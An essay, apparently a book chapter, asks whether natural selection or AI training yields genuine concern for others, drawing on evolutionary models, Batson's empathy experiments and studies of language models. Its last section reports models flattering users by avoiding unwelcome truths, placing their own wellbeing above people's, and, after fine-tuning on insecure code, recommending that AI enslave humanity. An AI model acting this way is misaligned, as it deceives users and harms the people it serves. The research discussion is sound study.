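In these models, people care about the same payoffs that determine how many offspring they have, whereas real people have many separate wants. In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked why selection did not give people just one desire, to have offspring, and leave them to work out how to satisfy it.

They concluded that such a desire would be best only for someone who started life with correct beliefs about how the world works, including how much a sweet fruit or a sleepless night with a baby adds to the expected number of surviving children. Real people start with these beliefs mistaken or missing, and one lifetime is too short to learn the right ones. Suppose that more attentive care raises a baby's chance of survival from 50% to 60%. To be reasonably sure of noticing the difference, someone would have to compare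 several hundred babies given each kind of care, and no parent has that many. But over many generations, parents who simply wanted to comfort a crying baby would have left more descendants.

Selection can't supply all the information a woman needs, however, because her ancestors could not have encountered this year's berries or her particular baby. She has to find out where the berries are and why the baby is crying. A direct want lets her use what she knows about her surroundings without having to know how her actions affect reproduction. This is also why Schulz expects desires to do better than reflexes where the best response varies.

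The argument makes it unsurprising that a parent wants a child to be well without any thought of grandchildren, but it doesn't show that selection must have produced this particular want. A wish for the crying to stop is also a direct want, and it would lead many parents to get up and tend to the child.

### Friendliness on a grid

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated how preferences spread among 540 agents on a grid of 900 squares whose opposite edges join. In each round, every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours (at most eight). Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.1, and the cooperator loses 1.

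Each agent has an inherited "friendliness", which is the weight it gives its neighbours' payoffs when it decides whether to cooperate. On average, 5% of the agents die each round, and offspring of the survivors replace them. Survivors with higher payoffs are more likely to be the parents. Friendliness mutates in one birth in twenty, and four out of five mutations lower it. Grund and colleagues started every run with selfish agents who all defected.

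When offspring moved to random empty squares, friendliness did not spread. At these payoffs, an agent whose friendliness is above about 0.48 cooperates whatever its neighbours do. If it is surrounded by defectors, it earns very little and usually dies without offspring. But when offspring settled on the empty square nearest their parent, average friendliness stayed low for a time and then rose within a few generations, and most agents began to cooperate.

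The sudden rise depends on agents with moderate friendliness, who cooperate only if enough of their neighbours do. An agent with a friendliness of 0.4 needs one cooperator among five neighbours. If it has none, it defects and gets the same as a selfish agent would. Selection therefore can't remove its friendliness, although the downward changes at birth slowly reduce it. If an unconditional cooperator is then born next to several such agents, they start to cooperate, and their neighbours may follow. Cooperators in a cluster get far more than the defectors around them, and their offspring settle close by. Selection could favour the motive only once it affected behaviour, though it was already present in the population.

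Grund and colleagues contrast their model with explanations that rely on reputation, punishment or favouritism towards genetic relatives. But when offspring settle beside their parents, an agent's neighbours are often its relatives, so the simulation is probably an example of kin selection that works through preferences. It adds to the older models mainly by explaining why cooperation can appear so abruptly.

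### Learning agents with evolved rewards

The agents on the grid never learn. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) combined evolution with learning, much as Turner and Byrnes think happened in humans. They had neural networks play two video games in groups of five. In Cleanup, players collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near remaining apples, so players who quickly pick them all are left with none.

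During its lifetime, each agent learned from two rewards. One was its score in the game, which was the apples it collected minus the points it lost when players fined one another. The other came from a tiny separate network inside the agent, which took in how many rewards each player had recently received and produced an extra reward or penalty. Evolution changed this network from one generation to the next, but only the game's rewards counted towards fitness. An agent could therefore learn to value another player's apples even though those apples did nothing for its own fitness.

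Agents without the inner network scored a group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Agents that had their own inner networks and met at random did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because the inner rewards tended to evolve to be selfish. Scores became very high when agents were grouped by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. The same grouping did not help agents that had no inner network, and so no heritable motive for selection to act on, presumably because they went on learning only from their own apples.

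In another version, agents met at random, but all five players in a game used a copy of the same inner network. The researchers kept the inner networks whose groups collected the most in total. These groups did as well as the groups of matched cooperators. This is weaker evidence about nature, because the researchers selected the inner networks for the group's success. But it shows that such selection can produce inner rewards for other players' success that nobody programmed. In Cleanup, the best inner networks mostly made other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, they developed two parts with opposite effects, which Wang and colleagues think may have been needed to stop players from taking too many apples.

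The agents also knew exactly how much every other player had received. Ben can judge only by Ana's face and voice, and she may be pretending.

### What a weight does and does not show

Economists describe a person's choices using a weight on someone else's payoff. If a woman will give up one unit of food whenever it brings her brother more than three, her choices fit a weight of 1/3. The weight would be the same whether she wants him to be well fed for his own sake or wants to avoid the guilt she expects to feel if he goes hungry, provided that guilt is about a third as unpleasant as her own hunger.

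The same would be true even of something with no feelings. In *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a review of Bester and Güth's paper, 鵜野 points out that the paper's equations also describe two firms that set prices for similar products. Suppose each firm owns shares that entitle it to an amount equal to a third of the other's profit. Each now does best by maximising its own profit plus a third of its rival's, so it raises its price, and its rival responds by doing the same. Each firm gives the other's profit a weight of exactly 1/3, and both get the altruists' payoffs, but nobody would conclude that the firms care about each other.

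Behaviour that looks altruistic can also evolve without concern for others. In public goods experiments, people often pay to punish group members who contribute too little, even when they will never meet again. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated groups of four in which each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished. They gave different populations different kinds of preference and let the willingness to punish evolve from zero. Agents that disliked contributing at least as much as others and getting no more, but didn't mind unfairness in their own favour, evolved to punish about as much as people do in the experiments.

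The models do count against one of the egoist's arguments, Alexander's inference from natural selection that people help in order to get something back. In Bester and Güth's model, the altruist treats her partner's effort as given and accepts a lower payoff than she could have had, because she gives some weight to his payoff. Her altruism spreads because he responds by working harder, but she need not want that response. So selection can favour people who do not aim at their own material advantage, and can sometimes remove people who do.

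Hedonism is harder to test in this way, because a hedonist can give her partner's losses any weight if they make her feel bad enough. Selection can favour an altruist over her only if the two sometimes act differently, or if other people can tell them apart and prefer the altruist.

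## What experiments show about human and animal motives

A hedonist and an altruist should act differently when there is an easier way to feel better than helping. Daniel Batson began setting up such situations in experiments around 1980, and his experiments are still the main evidence that any creature shaped by selection has an ultimate desire for another's good.

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is about empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes as an other-oriented emotion, such as sympathy, felt for someone in need. According to Batson, people who feel it want the other person to be better off as an end in itself. He distinguishes it from personal distress, the anxious or upset feeling that can also come from watching someone suffer, and accepts that distress leads people to help for their own benefit. The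 hypothesis could therefore be true even if most human helping were selfish. May (2011) notes in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that the hypothesis entails that egoism is false, since a single exception would refute egoism.

### How behaviour can reveal a motive

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain their method with a story about Suzie, a music lover who is unusually attentive to a rich colleague one morning. He can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert, because her attentiveness would serve either aim. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two concert tickets. If she then walks past the colleague and invites somebody else, he can be fairly sure she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

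An experimenter can treat helping in the same way. She identifies something a helper might gain, such as relief or praise, and arranges for some participants to get it without helping. If people who feel empathy then stop helping, the gain was their goal. If they help as much as before, it wasn't, although they may have wanted some other gain.

Batson and Shaw accept that people can be wrong about why they help. But their method doesn't rely on what participants say about their motives, so Alexander's self-deceived egoist is no special problem for it.

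### Taking Elaine's place

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes once gave alms to a beggar and explained that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. The desire to relieve one's own distress is the most common egoistic explanation of why empathy leads people to help, and Batson and four colleagues tested it in 1981.

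In one experiment, 44 female students each watched another student, Elaine, on what they believed was live television. Elaine seemed to be getting electric shocks while she worked on a memory task, but she was acting and the participants were watching a recording. After two of the ten trials, she appeared to be suffering, and she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her very sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

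The experimenters varied how easily participants could leave. Half expected to watch only the first two trials, so a participant who refused could leave at once. The others expected to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the participant's own or very different.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Elaine seemed unlike the participant | Elaine seemed like the participant |
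| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

If Hobbes was right about everybody, both columns should show less helping when escape was easy. The women who had little in common with Elaine did help less, but those who felt similar to her helped at least as often when they could easily leave. Each cell contained only eleven women, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person. With easy escape, though, ten of the eleven similar women helped, compared with two of the eleven dissimilar women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about two of every thousand experiments.

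Batson and Shaw report more than half a dozen experiments with this design. Making escape easy reduced helping only among people who felt more distress than empathy.

An egoist can reply that leaving the room would not have ended the distress, because a participant who sympathised with Elaine would have kept thinking about her. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by telling some participants that a memory technique would soon make them forget the person in need. Empathy still increased helping among people who expected to forget. This is good evidence against the simple form of Hobbes's explanation, if participants believed the technique would work.

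### Fear of blame

People who feel sorry for someone may also expect others to think badly of them if they do nothing. Batson and Shaw describe two studies from 1986 in which women could help a lonely young woman. Some believed that she and the experimenter would find out if they refused, and others believed that nobody would. Empathy increased helping in both cases, so the participants did not help just to avoid other people's disapproval.

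Guilt is harder to remove, because people can feel it without an audience. Batson and Shaw reasoned that most people will accept a good excuse not to feel guilty. In a 1988 experiment, participants could volunteer to take a stranger's shocks, but had to pass a test before they could take them. The experimenters told some participants that most students passed and others that most failed. If told that most failed, a person who wanted only to avoid guilt could volunteer, make little effort, and have a good excuse for failing.

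People with little empathy did worse on the test when they thought it was hard, while people who felt a lot of empathy did better, as we would expect if they wanted to qualify. In another study, the excuse for not helping was a pledge form showing that only two of the seven people asked before had agreed to help. Participants with little empathy were less likely to help when the form showed that two people had agreed than when it showed five, but those with more empathy were not.

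These studies do not rule out the possibility that people help in order to avoid guilt that no excuse could relieve. Batson and Shaw concede that no experiment could offer a way out to people who expected to punish themselves automatically in every situation, but they think few people are like this. A defender of egoism could reply that only empathy produces such guilt, which would explain why the excuses worked on people who didn't feel empathy. Such guilt would be as unresponsive to evidence as the protected belief of Stich's hedonistic mother.

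### Pride, joy and relief from sadness

People may also help in order to feel proud of themselves, in which case it should matter to them that they are the ones who help. In another experiment from 1988, participants expected to be able to save someone from electric shocks without any downside for themselves. Some then learned that by chance they wouldn't get to help, and some learned that the shocks had been cancelled. Participants who felt empathy were in a better mood when the other person was safe, whether or not they were the ones who had helped.

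A related study measured what people were thinking about as they decided whether to help a young woman who was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister after their parents had died. Participants named the ink colour of various words, which takes longer when a word relates to something on a person's mind. Among people with high empathy, those who helped were slower on words such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on "proud", "praise" or "guilt".

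The mood experiment counts against pride as the motive for helping, but it is compatible with another selfish motive. People might help because they look forward to sharing the other person's happiness, which they could do no matter who helped. Kyle Smith and two colleagues proposed this in 1989. They expected empathy to increase helping only if helpers would later learn how things had gone. Their overall results went against the idea, but one of their manipulations had failed, so they relied on a different analysis of the same data, which supported it.

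Batson's group therefore had participants listen to an interview with a woman in need, then choose between a second interview with her and one with somebody else. The experimenters told each participant that she had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the second interview. If participants wanted to share in her happiness, more of them should have chosen to hear from her when that chance was higher. Those with high empathy chose her more often than the others did, but her chance of improvement made no clear difference to their choices. The few signs of such an effect came from participants with low empathy.

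This is weaker evidence than the Elaine experiment, because choosing an interview doesn't help anyone. Still, someone seeking shared joy would have little reason to choose a conversation that would probably be sad.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. To test this, experimenters told some participants that they would soon have an enjoyable experience whether or not they helped. A study by Mark Schaller and Cialdini found weak signs that expecting this experience reduced helping, but in two studies by Batson's group it did not reduce the effect of empathy on helping. Batson and Shaw thought the sadness explanation was probably wrong, but acknowledged that they might be mistaken.

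### Whether helper and helped become one

By 1997 Cialdini accepted that Batson had in important respects won the argument about distress, guilt and sadness. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, published that year, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a different objection. When people take someone else's perspective or feel close to them, they may come to see part of themselves in that person. If the boundary between self and other blurs, selfishness and selflessness are no longer clearly distinct. Batson had already agreed that his hypothesis requires self and other to be distinct.

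In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They said how much help they would give on a seven-step scale, which started at nothing, then an apartment guide, and rose to offers of a place to stay. They also rated their empathy, distress and sadness, and their "oneness" with the person, meaning how much their own identity seemed to overlap with that person's. Empathy predicted helping, but in all three studies the effect disappeared once the researchers took oneness into account.

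Batson and his colleagues replied the same year with two experiments. They varied empathy and whether the person in need belonged to the participant's own group, and they measured merging in several ways. Empathy increased helping in both experiments, and merging did not explain the increase. Batson's team also objected to Cialdini's method, because his participants had only imagined an eviction and said what they would do. People feel both empathy and closeness towards their sisters, and when two measures rise together, researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in a statistical analysis.

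The merging proposal also has a weakness that better data wouldn't fix. Cialdini and colleagues say that people who feel at one with someone do not confuse their own body or situation with the other person's. So a woman who gives up her bed to her evicted sister knows which of them will sleep on the floor. If she wants her sister to be comfortable for her sister's sake, the desire is about somebody else, however much of herself she sees in her sister. Merging would support egoism only if it made her believe that she was the one who had been evicted.

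Cialdini and colleagues also infer from Hamilton's theory that the self in "self-interest" can be located in another person's body. This makes the same mistake as inferring that people are selfish because their genes are.

Philosophers who have examined all the evidence are more cautious than Batson. Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder concluded in 2010 that the research had not resolved the debate, though it had made "illuminating progress". In 2016 Stich called the evidence for altruism increasingly impressive but was "not entirely convinced" that Batson had ruled out every alternative.

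### Whether the results hold up

Many of the early experiments were small, and psychologists have since become warier of small samples. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a much larger experiment online and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants learned about a person in distress and wrote to that person. Those who felt more empathic concern gave better support, while neither self-oriented emotions nor a sense of overlap with the person explained their help. These results fit Batson's account and count against Cialdini's.

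The same experiment raised a problem with how psychologists produce empathy. Batson often asked one group to imagine how the person in need felt and another to remain objective. McAuliffe's team found that instructions to stay objective lowered empathic concern, but instructions to imagine the person's feelings did not clearly raise it above its usual level. Their 2020 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found the same pattern. Batson's "high-empathy" participants may therefore have been reacting as people normally do, while the others held back their concern. This suggests that concern is common outside the laboratory. However, participants told to be objective may also infer that the experimenter doesn't expect them to help, which would reduce helping for reasons unrelated to empathy.

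Batson's hypothesis concerns people in need, which may also explain why some studies find no effect. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* used a common perspective-taking exercise before such a game, played for real money, and found that it did not make people more generous. A player who is only waiting for a share may not seem to need anything. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, by contrast, participants saw pictures of the recipient suffering and then gave away over 70% of their money on average.

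The second result also bears on whether people share money only to follow a rule of fairness, a motive that is neither egoistic nor altruistic. Without the empathy induction, people tended to divide the money about equally, which fits that motive, but a person who wanted only to be fair would give no more than half.

Stich points out that all of Batson's participants were American and nearly all were college students, who often differ psychologically from people elsewhere. Even if Batson is right about them, their concern for others for their own sake might be a product of their culture. *Cognitive and existential-motivational pathways from empathy to prosocial behavior* cites several samples of Chinese students in which more empathic people also helped more, along with meta-analyses that found a moderate to large relationship across many kinds of helping. These findings make it less likely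 that the link between empathy and helping is peculiarly American. They don't show what the helpers ultimately wanted, because people who helped only to relieve their own distress would also help more if they felt more of it.

### Toddlers who fetch what an adult has dropped

Very young children have had less time than adults to learn what they might gain by helping. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months with ten problems. In one, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it but couldn't get it. In another, he tried to put an armful of magazines into a cabinet and bumped against its closed doors. He never thanked or rewarded the children, but 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually helped within a few seconds, before he had looked at them or asked for help. When he threw the peg down on purpose, they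 were much less likely to fetch it, so they were not just handing him things for fun.

Two years later Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. When the toys stopped, these children helped only about half the time, while children who had never received anything helped nearly nine times in ten. If the children had been helping because they hoped for toys, those who had never received any should have helped less than the others.

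The experiments rule out an immediate reward as the children's goal, but not a reward they had learned to expect at home, where parents often encourage and thank toddlers who help. In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured the pupils of two-year-olds, because pupils widen when a child is aroused. The children's pupils stayed wide if an adult in difficulty got no help, and narrowed by about the same amount whether the child or another adult helped. So the children were not simply trying to get credit for helping, much as Batson's participants were content for somebody else to stop the shocks.

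These results still fit Hobbes's explanation that people help others to relieve their own distress. Pupil measurements show that seeing someone in difficulty raised the children's physiological arousal and that seeing the problem solved lowered it, which is what would happen if they helped to calm themselves. The children had no easy way to leave, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would do that instead of helping. A child might also want the peg back on the line because she likes to see a job finished, rather than because she cares about the person she is helping.

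### Rats that open a door

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put pairs of cage-mate rats into an arena for an hour a day over twelve days. One rat could move about, and the other was shut in a narrow tube with a door that only the free rat could open. Of 30 rats with a trapped cage-mate, 23 learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When there was also a tube of chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

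The tests with a toy rat and an empty tube show that the rats weren't just curious about doors, but they may have freed their cage-mates for company. Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues tried to rule this out by making the door open into a separate arena, and the free rats kept opening it. But these rats had already learned to open the door when it brought them company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested rats without that experience and found that they learned readily to free their partners only if the two could then be together.

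A Japanese experiment from 2015 suggests that a desire for company does not fully explain why rats help each other. Nobuya Sato and colleagues put a rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and its cage-mate soon learned to open a door that let it out. When there was no water, the cage-mates seldom opened the door, though doing so would have brought them the same company. Many also let the rat out of the water before opening another door that led to chocolate.

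The other rat's distress therefore seems to matter, but it may matter only because it is unpleasant to hear and smell. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal's group gave free rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats still opened the tube when it held chocolate but largely stopped freeing trapped rats. We would expect this if undrugged rats open the door to relieve their own distress, but also if the drug dulled their concern for the trapped rat, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A rat in a walled arena also has no equivalent of Batson's easy escape, and even if it had one, its behaviour could be a fairly fixed response to alarm, with no ultimate desire behind it.

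### A kidney for a stranger

Each year in the United States, a few hundred people give a kidney to someone they have never met. The operation takes weeks to recover from, and roughly one to three donors in ten thousand die of it. In a 2017 experiment by Kruti Vekaria, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and others, 21 of these donors and 39 other people chose between keeping a larger sum of money and splitting a smaller one with somebody else, who might be anyone from their closest friend to a stranger. Both groups were generous to people close to them. The other participants became much less generous as the relationship became more distant, but the donors' generosity fell far less.

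Donors can't expect repayment from someone who may never learn their name. Relief from distress is also an unlikely motive, because a person who only wanted to stop thinking about kidney disease could do so much more easily. Donors usually have to seek out the need themselves, complete months of medical and psychological tests, and confirm repeatedly that they want to go on. They can withdraw at any point, and hospitals will keep the reason confidential, so they have an easy way out for far longer than the participants in Batson's experiments did.

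Other selfish motives fit the facts better. Giving a kidney may bring someone lasting pride, a sense of purpose, or admiration. Some donors believe that God will reward them. The money experiment doesn't rule out these motives, since a person who sees herself as generous may want to live up to that in small things too. Donors also choose to take part, whereas Batson assigned his participants to conditions at random. Donors' behaviour can show that some people have unusual concern for strangers, but not how common it is.

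### What behaviour cannot settle

Cialdini and colleagues objected more generally that Batson excluded selfish motives one at a time and in different situations. Suppose a man wants to avoid guilt and to escape distress, and either motive is enough to make him help Elaine. He will still help because of the distress if an experimenter gives him an excuse not to, and because of the guilt if she lets him leave early. Each experiment seems to exclude a selfish motive, though he never cares about Elaine for her own sake.

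Batson's group used electric shocks in its tests of distress, guilt, pride and sadness, so the differences between situations are a smaller problem than they seem. But each experiment usually removed only one of these motives, so people may still have helped because of another, like the man who feels both guilt and distress. An egoist who gives this explanation must also explain why people with little empathy, who presumably dislike guilt and distress too, stopped helping when they had an excuse not to help or could leave. The egoist has to suppose that empathy adds several selfish motives at once, that each is strong enough to produce help by itself, and that experimenters detected none of them when they measured people's thoughts or moods.

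An untested selfish motive could still explain the results, and no finite number of experiments could exclude every such motive. The same is true of most claims about causes we can't observe directly, so it isn't a special reason to believe in egoism. Batson and Shaw argue that egoism used to have the advantage of simplicity, because it explained all helping with a single kind of motive. An egoist who adds a new selfish motive after every experiment gives up that advantage. An ultimate desire for the other's welfare better explains the current results for people who feel empathy, though someone could still think of a simple selfish motive that explains them better. The evidence from toddlers and rats doesn't yet favour concern over relief as clearly.

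Some desires are also hard to classify as either self-interested or altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire that I be the one to relieve my friend's suffering, which is partly about me and partly about my friend. Batson's mood experiment suggests that his participants did not mind who helped, but many parents probably mind who comforts their child.

Experiments of this type also couldn't identify a hedonist like the mother Stich imagined if her protected belief were that she would feel bad until Elaine was really safe. Like an altruist, she wouldn't leave early, accept an excuse, or believe a promise that she would soon forget about Elaine.

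## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can test language models in ways that Batson could not test people. They can put the same question to a model thousands of times, retrain it, and examine its internal activity. Gradient descent, which trains these models, is therefore the second optimisation process, after natural selection, whose products we can test for concern about others. Several groups have run such tests since 2025.

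A language model is first trained on human text and then, usually, rewarded for answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, score highly. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog has died, and it replies gently. It may be imitating the gentle replies of kind people in the text it learned from. It may have learned to appear kind because raters gave gentle replies high scores. Or it may have acquired a value, meaning that something in the network selects replies for their effect on the woman, and would still do so where neither the text nor the ratings gave any guidance.

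All three explanations predict the gentle reply. A network could also come to have a value through imitation and reward, much as Piccinini and Schulz's recruit came to care about his comrades by being rewarded. To find out what guides the network's choices now, we need situations in which the explanations predict different choices.

### Thousands of forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability that the model would choose outcome *x* over outcome *y*. They then looked for an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each outcome that would best reproduce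 these probabilities:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. If that number is 0, the model chooses each outcome half the time, and if it is 1, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

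A model's utilities can be used to calculate how it trades some people's interests against others'. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country usually followed a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for two countries, one life in the country with the higher *b* is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other, where *d* is the difference in *b*. By this method, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Its choices also implied that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

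These rates are very sensitive to small changes in the answers. When *a* is 1, a difference in *b* of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 0.7 gives two to one.

One critic reran the test with the published code. The original question asked whether it was better to save people in one country or another, without saying that the others would die. When the critic spelled out who would die under each option, the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6:1 to less than 2:1. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, also gave far more weight to healthy years of life for "you" than to the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant, so some of the apparent selfishness may come from reading "you" as an ordinary person. Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to measure reactions to news about the world, and that the rates came much closer to 1:1 when models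 reasoned before answering.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair of 11 countries when given a scale with a neutral midpoint. Without the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. The neutral answers could mean that GPT-4o weighs all lives equally, but we would also expect them from a model that had only learned to appear fair, since raters would probably reward even-handed answers. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a method like Mazeika's to race and sex in newer models and found that only Grok 4 Fast treated the groups roughly equally. Those results may also depend on how the questions were worded.

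In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and varied the task around it. Five models chose between 50 outcomes either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings (average correlation 0.96). But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

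A person's answers also depend on the setting, but we would doubt that someone cared much about strangers' lives if her concern disappeared whenever she stopped writing a school essay. But Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read.

Measurements of AI models' preferences about their own treatment are also unstable. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five methods to measure eight models' preferences about 15 such outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the method used. Hung estimated that a reliable profile would require about 38 methods. We can't yet say how a model trades its interests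 against people's, because we don't have a stable measure of its interests.

The models' broad ranking does survive these changes. They still prefer saving lives to receiving money and rate nuclear war as terrible. Learning to imitate human writing would produce this ranking, since most human writing agrees with it, and so would training by reward. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models have similar preferences because they learned from overlapping text. The forced choices could also reflect a value the models hold, but they give no particular reason to think so.

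### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can say it prefers one value to another without acting on that preference. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares how models rank 16 values when asked with the ranking implied by the actions they choose in written dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.28 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these models' stated rankings were no guide to their choices.

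The actions in those dilemmas were still hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on choices they then had to carry out. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions like those people post on the website Quora, then answered the one it chose. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a question affected the choice.

Models favoured questions where a good answer could help most, choosing them about three times in four over otherwise similar questions. They also favoured questions in a distressed tone. These results are consistent with concern for the person asking. But the models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy".

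Someone who cares about a friend will sometimes tell her that her business plan won't work, while someone who wants to be liked will change the subject. The models' avoidance of giving bad news is therefore evidence that training rewarded them for appearing kind, since raters presumably score welcome answers higher. It isn't decisive, because kind people also dislike giving bad news, and a model that chose the other question may have expected to be more helpful to that question's author.

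Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that the researchers had written to invite the sort of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. Models almost always chose these over questions from people on Quora. We can learn little about selfishness from this, because nobody was left worse off when a model passed over their question. A similar experiment could be informative if the model believed that the person it passed over would get no help from anyone else.

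### Bad code and general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training can change how a model treats people in general. They took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. After this training, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, with some answers recommending that AI systems enslave humanity.

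According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The code in the teaching examples was just as insecure, so the change must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

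Imitation explains well why a model trained to write insecure code might also give malicious advice about marriage or money. The model has learned to write as many kinds of people, and it can produce insecure code most easily by writing as someone who wishes the user harm. Such a person would give malicious advice on other subjects too. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity linked to malicious characters that largely controlled the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore the model's earlier behaviour.

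Training on bad code could make a model less kind in other settings even if it had only learned to appear kind. We might expect the training to affect little besides the model's code, because the ratings for kindness elsewhere hadn't changed. But a network may store "be what raters like" as a single tendency, so weakening it in one place would weaken it everywhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which fits this explanation.

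The model's original concern for people need not have been shallow just because further training removed it. A programmer who spent a month writing bad code for money would not come to favour enslaving people, but further training alters the network's parameters directly, which is closer to brain surgery than to a month at work. Stich's altruistic mother could also lose her love for her baby through a brain injury, and it would have been real love until then. The experiments do show that a model's attitude to people isn't separate from how it does its tasks, and that a change to one can spread to the other.

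Training can also push a model's preferences in a direction people favour. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't in the training examples.

### Donation games over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had copies of a language model play a game with selection built in. Each agent begins with 10 units. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one agent, the donor, decides how many units to give up. The other receives twice that number, and the roles switch in the next round. If a donor with 10 units gives 5 to a partner with 10, the pair's total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor is left with 5. After the last round, the half of the agents with the most units survives. New agents replace the rest, receive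 advice from the survivors, and write their own strategies.

Over ten generations, donations increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The rules were the same each time, so the difference must come from how developers trained the models.

Donors see information about how their partner has behaved. By Nowak's condition, helping can benefit the helper through reputation here if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation is above 1/2. A generous agent can therefore end up with more units than a stingy one if others reward generosity. Every agent is instructed to maximise its own units, so an agent could give for this reason without caring about anyone.

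The models may also be imitating human writing, which is full of advice about fairness and favours and includes discussions of games like this one. Or training may have rewarded them for appearing kind, teaching them that generous strategies make a good impression. A gift in a round that the donor knew to be the last would be better evidence of care for others, because nobody could repay it and it would reduce the donor's chance of surviving. Even then, the donor might only be copying the behaviour of decent people.

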